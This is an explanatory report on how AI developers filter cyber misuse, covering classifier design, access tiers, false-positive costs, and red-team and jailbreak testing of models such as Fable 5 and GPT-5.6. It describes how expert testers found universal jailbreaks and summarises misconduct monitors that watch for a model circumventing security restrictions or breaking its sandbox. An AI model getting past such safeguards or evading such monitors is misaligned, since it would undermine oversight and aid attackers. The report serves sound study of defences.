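A classifier needs many labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. Real harmful ones are scarce, and their mix depends on what attackers send. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way around both problems. The method begins with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with in some subject. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

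A language model then turns each rule into many sample requests and answers. It also rewrites them in other languages, styles and formats, including those of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to respond more to a request's meaning than to its wording. The harmless examples are as important as the harmful ones, because a classifier trained only on attacks and cookery questions might learn to flag anything technical. A constitution for hacking would need to produce pairs of similar requests, one harmless and one harmful, such as a student's question about why a certain kind of memory error is dangerous and a demand for code that exploits one in a particular product.

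Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier on requests and another on answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system can therefore stop an answer before the harmful part is finished, without making the user wait for a check at the end.

When a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier, which takes far less time than retraining the main model. People can also discuss and correct the written rules. However, the classifier may score a technique inaccurately if nobody wrote a rule about it, or if the language model rarely produced realistic examples of it.

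Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as extending the coverage of its earlier ones, but its launch post gives no details of their training. The published research mainly tested classifiers on questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Hacking is probably harder to describe in rules, because so much of it is dual use.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

A classifier that is itself a language model has to read every exchange, though nearly all of them are harmless. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor that reads the request and the answer together, since an answer can look harmless without the request. Running this classifier on every exchange would take a lot of compute, so a check that needs much less runs first.

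The cheap check is a linear probe on the model's activations, and it examines all traffic. Only the exchanges that it finds suspicious go to the larger classifier. If the probe costs $c_1$ per exchange, the larger classifier costs $c_2$, and the probe passes on a share $e$ of exchanges, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

As an invented example, suppose the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as writing the answer, the larger classifier uses 25%, and the probe passes 2% of exchanges on to the larger classifier. The average is then 0.1% + 0.02 × 25% = 0.6%, about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the larger classifier every time. Cunningham and colleagues reported a similar 40-fold reduction compared with using their larger classifier alone.

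Another advantage is that users normally don't notice when the probe flags a harmless exchange, because the larger classifier clears it. The developer can therefore make the probe very sensitive, since its false alarms mostly use extra compute rather than annoy customers. But the larger classifier only checks exchanges that the probe flags, so adding the probe can only lower the share of harmful exchanges caught. If the probe flags 99% of harmful exchanges and the larger classifier recognises 95% of those, the system catches 94%. Cunningham and colleagues partly made up for this by combining the two classifiers' scores, which lets each correct some of the other's mistakes.

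### Anthropic's four categories

A score only means something once the developer has settled which requests count as harmful. For Fable 5, Anthropic divided cybersecurity into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | writing ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion | block every request |
| High-risk dual use | developing an exploit | block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known defenders |
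| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | repairing a flaw that somebody has already identified | allow, and treat any block as a likely false positive |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, or could do extreme damage. They include wiping data, sabotaging power or water systems, and spreading malware. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as avoiding detection by security software. It blocks them anyway because they are common in real attacks and potentially very harmful.

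High-risk dual use covers much of the everyday work of penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester gains access, acquires more privileges and moves between machines, just as an intruder would. The only difference is that the tester has authorisation, which a classifier can't verify. An intruder could easily claim to have it too. Anthropic therefore blocks the activity for all users of Fable, including those with a good reason for it.

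For low-risk dual use, the classifiers' behaviour is deliberately less predictable. Anthropic isn't very worried about these requests and would prefer to allow more of them, but blocking many of them gives it more confidence that it will also catch similar high-risk requests. Much of the safety margin falls within low-risk dual use, and some of it extends into benign use.

Some of the categories are hard to distinguish. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. An analyst studying malware and a criminal debugging it might paste in the same file and ask why a function behaves as it does. The classifier has to infer the purpose from the rest of the conversation, or from whether the answer explains the malware or improves it.

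The stranger asked for an undiscovered flaw in hospital software and a working exploit, and both requests fall under high-risk dual use. He would get the same treatment if the hospital had hired him as a tester. Most of the volunteer's request is benign, since she wants to repair her own code. But she also asked the model to look for errors nobody has identified yet, and Anthropic needed a more complicated rule for that.

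### When finding a flaw counts as high-risk

Defenders need to search for flaws, so Anthropic didn't want Fable 5 to refuse all such searches. It set out to block only "high-uplift" finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Finding a flaw that other models could also find counts as low-risk.

The rule follows from the idea of uplift. If an attacker can get the same result from another model, blocking Fable barely slows him down, but a defender who relies on Fable loses a useful tool. But if only Fable can find a flaw, the block may keep the attacker from learning about it. Anthropic also points to the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers.

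Anthropic has Fable 5's classifiers block automatic exploit generation even when the flaw is publicly known. This is because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw, or work out the flaw from the patch that repairs it.

The rule about finding flaws is sensible in principle but hard for a classifier to apply. When the volunteer submits her code, nobody knows whether it contains a flaw or how hard one would be to find. A classifier that reads the request has to estimate both from signs such as the kind of software involved. One that reads the answer can detect the flaw, but still has to estimate whether other models would have found it.

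What a classifier should block also changes as other models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, has since performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Other widely available models can probably find more flaws now than they could in June, so a classifier based on the models available then would now block searches that provide little uplift.

### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

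Anthropic relaxed the rule within three months. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, all users can now have the model look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Its safeguards otherwise aim to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's. The volunteer's whole request is therefore now allowed. The stranger could ask about flaws in the hospital program if he had its source code, which companies often keep private, but the safeguards should still stop him from getting an exploit.

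Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than Fable 5 because the newer model is better at hacking. It also reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch. False positives could fall despite the wider margin if the classifier has become better at telling requests apart, so that fewer harmless ones get suspicious scores. The count may also leave out harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, since the system card describes false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block".

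Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, seems to have kept this arrangement. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, which Anthropic had classed as high-risk dual use. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked cyber requests, while the newer Opus 5 answers the blocked biology ones. Pogorelec mentions no change to the four categories.

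In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. Either a more accurate classifier or a narrower safety margin would produce such a drop, and we can't determine which it was from the number of blocks alone.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI also combines trained refusals with classifiers and later review, but it relies more on the model's own refusals. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly strengthened the system around the model by adding activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse and extending its defences against universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of forbidden requests. For Astra, it worked further on the model's own refusals, which reached 91.5% on its cyber jailbreak tests.

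OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests of refusals on the model alone, without the classifiers used in production. The other layers therefore have to handle the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse. If a classifier missed one in twenty of those, about 0.4% of all requests in the test would get past both layers. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, and they may not. Layers help most when they use different information, because a request that the model mistakes for legitimate work could well look legitimate to a classifier too, particularly one that relies on the model's own activations.

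OpenAI's safeguards judge a request partly by the user's other conversations. A question about how a login system works is unremarkable on its own, but it is more suspicious if the same user spent the previous week asking about one company's network. OpenAI says that it improved its safeguards' ability to handle context across conversations for Astra, and that it widened the context of its monitoring for high-risk users in particular.

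Astra's stricter treatment of risky accounts comes from the model's own training, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In the earlier formula, the same question has a higher $p$ when it comes from a suspicious account. This lets OpenAI be strict with a few users without applying the same threshold to everyone. But misjudging an account is worse than misjudging a request, because it also affects many of the user's later requests.

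Anthropic's classifiers for Fable sort requests mainly by the activity involved. The company considers who is asking through its vetting for Mythos.

Both companies also review traffic afterwards, which OpenAI calls offline detection and threat disruption. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and any future model of similar or greater capability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it uses the data only for safety, never to train new Claude models, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Reviewers can use the records to find attacks spread over many requests and harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. A later review can't take back an answer, but it can be more thorough than a check that has to finish while the user waits, and its findings can be used to improve the next version of the classifiers.

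A separate set of classifiers also checks for misconduct by Astra itself rather than by the user. They check its reasoning and actions for unauthorised steps, such as trying to get around a security restriction during a programming job. If they flag something in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may have to review the action before the work continues. In software that customers build on OpenAI's models, the task stops. OpenAI warns that these interruptions can affect long-running work and tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

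## Whom do the filters hinder, and who gets access without them?

Attackers make up a tiny share of a popular model's users, so most of the people stopped by even an accurate filter will mean no harm. In a hypothetical example, a model handles 1,000,000 sessions, each by a different person, and 100 of them are malicious. The filter catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 99 attackers and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 honest users.

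Let $b$ be the share of sessions that are malicious, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. The malicious share of all flagged sessions is then

$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

In the example, this is just under 1%. For even half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 10,000.

A stricter threshold catches more attackers but also blocks more honest users. The middle row of this table repeats the example above, and all the figures are invented.

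| Threshold | Attackers stopped | Honest users blocked | Honest users blocked per attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| lenient (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 90 | 1,000 | 11 |
| middle (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |
| strict (catches 100%, wrongly flags 5%) | 100 | 49,995 | 500 |

The averages in the last column understate how many more honest users are blocked for each additional attacker stopped as the filter is tightened. Going from the lenient threshold to the middle one stops nine more attackers and blocks about 9,000 more honest users, or 1,000 for each attacker. The next step stops one more attacker and blocks another 39,996 honest users. That step is worthwhile only if the one attacker would do more harm than all the additional mistaken blocks combined. This could be true of someone about to shut down a hospital network, but is very unlikely to be true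 of someone who wants help scanning a website.

### What the 5% figure leaves out

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions at Fable 5's launch includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is only an upper limit on false positives, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out. It also includes blocks related to biology, chemistry and attempts by competitors to distil the model.

An average over all users shows little about how the filter affects people who do security work. Suppose they account for 3% of sessions, and the filter blocks all of their sessions but only 1% of everybody else's. The overall rate is 3% + 0.97% = 3.97%, which is under 5%, although no security worker can use the model for their job. These percentages are invented, but they are consistent with Anthropic's figure.

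Security workers began complaining within days. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO Online that the system had rerouted his routine work to Opus 4.8, including incident response, intrusion detection and basic forensics. CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026) suggested that, if wider testing confirmed Lee's experience, the classifiers might be detecting security topics in general instead of separating harmless requests from malicious ones.

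*Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a similar complaint from Varin Khera, co-founder of SECStrike.ai. In his company's tests, legitimate security prompts triggered the fallback much more than 5% of the time. Even mentioning CVEs, the catalogue entries for publicly known flaws, often triggered it. Khera mistook Anthropic's 5% figure for a false-positive rate, but his comparison still shows how different the model looked to someone who used it only for security.

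SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* reports two more cases. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, said Fable refused even to read a blog post that touched on security. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, said asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards.

However, Endor Labs, a security vendor, tested Fable 5 on 200 security-relevant coding tasks shortly after the launch and saw no content-policy blocks. That is better evidence about coding than Suiche's single example, but it doesn't contradict Lee or Khera, who mostly investigate attacks and assess known flaws. The filters may have hindered incident responders much more than programmers, which would fit Anthropic's aim of keeping Fable useful for software development. None of the people who complained reported how many prompts they tried and how many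 were blocked, so we can't calculate a rate from their accounts.

### Later measurements

In July, a stricter classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic has since loosened the filters. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

These three numbers give a rough idea of who was getting blocked. If $x$ is the cyber share of Fable 5.1's blocks and all the others concerned biology, then

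$$0.60x + 0.40(1-x) = 0.55$$

and $x$ is 0.75. About three-quarters of the blocks would then have been for cybersecurity. The percentages are rounded and the equation ignores distillation, so the true share could be quite different. But security work is surely a much smaller part of what people use Fable for, which suggests that the blocks fell heavily on one group.

A fall in the number of blocks still doesn't show how often the filters interrupt defenders at work. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish the block rate for people it knows to be defenders, which it might calculate from the thousands of verified users' sessions it now has.

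<br>

Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 with its production safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with lighter safeguards, scored 60.9%. The benchmark tests work in a command-line terminal and involves no attackers, so any failures the filters cause are on tasks that honest users might need done. If the filters explain the whole gap, they prevented Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos could do. Some of the gap may be chance, since a model's score varies from run to run.

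Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes stop defensive security work, and said it expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

### One model, two products

A developer can relax a filter for chosen customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This gives filtering an advantage over removing the ability to hack, however well removal works.

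Defenders seem to benefit from the stronger model. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published flaws. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Blocked cyber requests to Fable go to the older Opus 4.8, so a defender without access to Mythos may miss more flaws than that.

Anthropic began sharing Mythos in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure critical software a head start on attackers. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity.

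Those figures come from Anthropic and a survey of some partners, and they don't show how many of the flaws a weaker model would have found. A flaw also remains dangerous until somebody patches it. Gidi Cohen, head of the security company Bonfy.AI, told Mitchell that patching a severe flaw found by Mythos Preview takes about two weeks on average, while the model could build an exploit from a published flaw in under a day.

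### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran Glasswing alongside a separate programme that relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a single programme with three tiers. Every tier includes Mythos, and the tier determines which kinds of work the safeguards allow.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work allowed | Limit on users |
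|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | organisations and individuals | responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | none by default |
| Red Team Access | organisations | authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | authorised attacks on those systems, research into the most severe techniques | 25 |

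The volunteer with the open-source library can apply for Defense Access if she has a paid plan. According to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, she needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. She can review her own code without joining the programme, but joining would help if the filters kept stopping her from confirming a bug report.

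Red Team Access requires much more. An established testing firm must show a credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. A company's in-house team must document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Both must attest that they run background checks and use devices the organisation controls. Even if the hospital did hire the stranger as a tester, he can't get this tier as an individual. His firm could apply, but it would also need separate approval to use Claude on a client's systems.

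Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access, and existing Glasswing members move into this tier. Some activities are off limits in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and damage in the physical world. Anthropic warns members that the classifiers may still block work their tier allows.

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. This can be awkward for security teams, whose files may include details of unfixed flaws or evidence from a break-in. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will combine zero data retention with automated monitoring (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Eligible organisations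 will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control.

### Access to the results without the model

Anthropic also gives some customers the results of Mythos's work without letting them instruct the model. Its Claude Security product scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a patch has less opportunity to do that.

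This arrangement depends less on knowing the user's intentions, but it suits only tasks that the developer has planned for. An incident responder with unexpected questions about a strange file would still need direct access. A patch can also reveal the flaw it repairs, so the risk is lower but not zero.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. The programme is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers.

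Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals can apply. It reduces refusals on several general models, including GPT-6 Sol. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations and covers penetration testing and exploit development. Its members also get GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, and can seek separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

The tiers differ most on OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI tested Astra with Blue access before its release and planned to offer Blue members fewer refusals, but according to its current guide, only Red members get them. Blue members use Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard safeguards. An independent researcher can therefore get Anthropic's strongest model with lighter safeguards for defensive work, but not OpenAI's. OpenAI says it is working on extending the reduced refusals on Astra to Blue members.

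Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. Approved organisations must arrange any exemption from data retention separately. The lighter safeguards don't apply until someone enables them, so a company can limit them to the staff and projects that need them.

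### Do defenders lose more than attackers?

Critics argue that filters mainly hurt people who follow the rules. A defender whose employer has approved one model can't easily switch to another, while an attacker can use any tool that works. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer at Ledger, told Mitchell that attackers had had equivalent tools for months. He cited a wave of break-ins as proof, but break-ins alone don't show which tools the attackers used or whether Fable would have helped them more.

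If he is right, though, each block does less good. Suppose four out of five attackers whom the filter stops get the same help elsewhere. In the opening example, stopping one more attacker with the strict threshold would then prevent only a fifth of an attack on average. There would be nearly 200,000 mistaken blocks for each attack prevented, instead of 39,996.

Developers reply that they can't tell a hired tester from an intruder by reading their requests. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it said that strong and precise safeguards were hard to build because cybersecurity has both helpful and destructive uses. Knowing who is asking can help developers tell these uses apart.

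To use invented figures again, suppose 10,000 people ask for exploits, 100 of them are malicious, and an identity check admits 95% of the honest people and 5% of the malicious ones.

| | Honest | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone who asks | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| people who pass the check | 9,405 | 5 | 0.05% |
| people who don't | 495 | 95 | 16% |

The check makes it reasonable to relax the filter for people who pass. It also makes the remaining requests look much more suspicious, which gives the developer a reason to be stricter with everyone else. A stricter filter would hinder the 495 honest people who failed the check or couldn't apply.

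Existing access programmes exclude some legitimate users by design. Individuals can't get access to exploit development from Anthropic or OpenAI through the normal application route. Anthropic is also cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and about places where somebody could force an organisation to hand over its access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security companies spent two months lobbying for Mythos Preview. A security vendor with the best model has an advantage over one without it, and the AI companies profit from selling that advantage.

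The critics' case was stronger in June, when Anthropic offered Mythos to at most a few hundred organisations. Many defenders can now apply for Defense Access and may hear back within days. But that is little help to someone who discovers a break-in before joining, so Khera's complaint that the filters lock defenders out when they most need the model is still partly valid. How much the filters hinder attackers is a separate question, which depends on what other tools are available.

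### When an approved user is the attacker

Verification can establish who someone is, but not what they will do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The Frontier Model Forum warns about fabricated credentials and malicious employees. An honest member might also lose control of an account.

Even a low rate of misuse matters in a large programme. Suppose 200 organisations each give Red Team Access to 75 people, and one person in 10,000 misuses it in a given year. Among 15,000 people, the expected number is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is

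$$1 - 0.9999^{15{,}000} \approx 78\%$$

The numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic limits the number of users in its higher tiers. Each added user increases the chance of misuse and, with fewer filters, could do more damage than a member of the public.

The tiers limit what one bad member can do. Someone who gets Defense Access under false pretences still shouldn't be able to have Mythos develop exploits. Hardware keys and controlled devices protect against stolen accounts, though Anthropic relies partly on organisations to vouch for their own security controls. It also relies on testing teams to confirm that they have permission for each job, so a dishonest tester at an approved firm could lie about a target, much as an anonymous user could.

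The developer, though, knows which organisation the tester works for and normally has records of the session. It can withdraw access, and an investigator can start from this information. That risk may deter an employee who could lose their career, but it won't necessarily stop an intruder using that employee's account.

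## How well do the filters hold against expert testers?

An attacker who can't get an approved account can try to get past the filter instead. Developers try to find these bypasses, called jailbreaks, before criminals do. They search with software and their own staff, and they let outside experts attack the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. In 2026, testers found at least a narrow way past the safeguards of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. How much each result matters depends on what the jailbreak unlocked and how much time and help the testers had.

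### What a robustness test measures

A robustness test measures how hard it is to make a protected model do something its developer forbids. The result depends heavily on what the testers can see. An ordinary user learns only that a request failed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its outside testers a special version of the product that showed how the classifiers labelled each request. They could also read the reasoning of the model that makes the final decision to block. This told them which layer stopped a request and why, so someone without that access would probably need longer to find the same weakness.

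Testers may also face only part of the system. Some tests leave the classifiers off and measure only how often the model itself refuses. Others put new classifiers in front of an older model.

Total testing time is hard to interpret without knowing how it was divided among testers. A thousand hours could mean a thousand people who each tried for an hour, or six specialists who worked for a month. The specialists can build on what they learn, while most of the thousand will repeat one another's first ideas.

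Finally, testers have to define what counts as a successful jailbreak. A model that writes a few paragraphs about a forbidden subject has broken a rule, but it may not have helped anyone. A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, so a careful test checks whether the jailbroken model is still skilled. OpenAI did this with CyberGym, a public benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks normally and 83.0% under the best jailbreak OpenAI's automated search had found, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill.

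### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers, but only for requests in the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

The stranger who wants to attack hospital software might get a scan of the hospital's public website from a minor jailbreak, or an exploit for a single flaw from a narrow one. With a universal jailbreak, he could get help at every stage, from finding a flaw to moving between machines inside the hospital's network.

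Anthropic has since drafted a finer scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions:

| Criterion | Question | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | it greatly speeds up the work of experts |
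| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of task does it work? | one technique works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and prompting skill does an attack still need? | the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | it is already public |

Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

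Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to this flaw before any other tool could find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall without any improvement in the filter, because other tools can now find the same flaw.

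The scale is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. It is less useful for judging how robust a filter is, since a low rating may mean only that the forbidden answer was available elsewhere. The ratings also depend a good deal on judgement, and a developer rating jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to prefer low scores.

### The tests of 2025

The first large public tests of modern classifiers covered weapons rather than hacking. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 to anyone who could make a protected Claude model answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused far too many harmless questions to be usable in a product.

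In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version of its classifiers to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The newer classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests, which may have made them easier to beat, or the second group of testers may have been more skilled or luckier. Either way, testers' failure to beat the earlier version in 3,000 hours did not predict how the more usable version would perform.

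Two government agencies also found a range of vulnerabilities in Anthropic's classifiers, some of them after the classifiers were in use. Anthropic had given early and later versions to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AISI, which tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes in earlier tests to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*, UKTN's article on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. This was real progress, but from a very low starting point, since 40 times ten minutes is still less than seven hours. AISI found a way past every system it tested, and the level of protection varied between companies.

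### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI described GPT-5.5's safeguards as its strongest to date when it released the model in April 2026. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps.

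OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not check whether the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. The six-hour result therefore applies only to the safeguards before these updates.

OpenAI prepared GPT-5.6 more thoroughly. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single processor. In the first internal round, the best jailbreak from this search let an attacker solve 10% of the CyberGym tasks with the safeguards running. After OpenAI added further protections, the same jailbreak let the attacker solve none. Four private red-teaming firms also tested the system for over a month, starting on 3 June, and OpenAI addressed everything they found before launch.

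AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing. OpenAI confirms this in the model's system card and adds that AISI often found them within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks that involved finding flaws and developing exploits, and did not appear to reduce its performance on public benchmarks. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

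This is the strongest public evidence that experts can defeat a modern cyber filter. OpenAI published it about its own product, and the jailbreaks worked for long tasks rather than just isolated answers. The main qualification is that AISI's testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's safety policy, could read the monitor's reasoning and got immediate feedback on the classifiers' labels. A criminal would have none of this access, so "within hours" is probably too short an estimate for an outsider.

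OpenAI also tested its monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The system flagged 94.8% of high-risk exchanges in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity. The difference fits the view that hacking is harder to separate from legitimate work. The system would presumably do better on typical traffic, but an attacker can choose to send difficult cases.

### Claude Fable 5 before its launch

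In Anthropic's best-known result for Fable 5, a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they report, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. ITPro quotes the company as saying that outside red teams then also failed to find one. SC Media reports more mixed results from the individual tests.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | about 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | no universal jailbreak, two that each worked on one simpler task |
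| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours of trying to create ransomware | no success |
| Trajectory Labs | five days | one exploit for a Firefox flaw, no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, single requests only | no success |
| UK AISI | about two days | a jailbreak for single requests, later extended to some multi-step work |

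The two firms named in the table, 10a Labs and Trajectory Labs, tested Fable's safeguards on the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs tested an earlier version of the safeguards. The unnamed partner and AISI tested the version that Anthropic launched.

The bounty's numbers are less impressive than they sound. If 100,000 attempts took 1,000 hours, the average attempt took 36 seconds, so most participants must have sent quick requests or used software to send them. That is a reasonable test of whether simple tricks work, but a weaker test of whether the filters would stop someone who spends weeks refining one approach.

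Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, they had extended it to get the model to take several harmful steps with tools, but not to complete a long attack. We don't know whether another week would have been enough to get a complete attack. AISI called the findings interim because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

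Anthropic's internal test allows a fairer comparison between models. Automated attackers with up to 400 turns per task succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and some involved nothing harder than encrypting files on another computer. Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

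In the system card, Anthropic concluded that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that governments, private firms and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but that someone would probably find one eventually. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of nobody who had. The company also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view didn't include the hours or success rates that outsiders would need to judge it.

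A dispute over another claimed jailbreak shows that whether a filter has failed depends heavily on how testers define success. A researcher shared examples presented as dangerous output from Fable 5. According to Kovacs, Anthropic replied that Fable had not produced some of the examples and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The examples Fable did produce would count as filter failures if testers count any answer on a forbidden subject, but not if they require the answer to give real help to someone trying to cause harm.

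### What Astra's 91.5% means

GPT-6 Astra itself refused 91.5% of the jailbreak attempts in a fixed set of prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts, with instructions to get past GPT models' refusals. Allowing for chance, the true rates probably lie between 88% and 94% for Astra and between 54% and 64% for Sol, so chance can't explain the gap.

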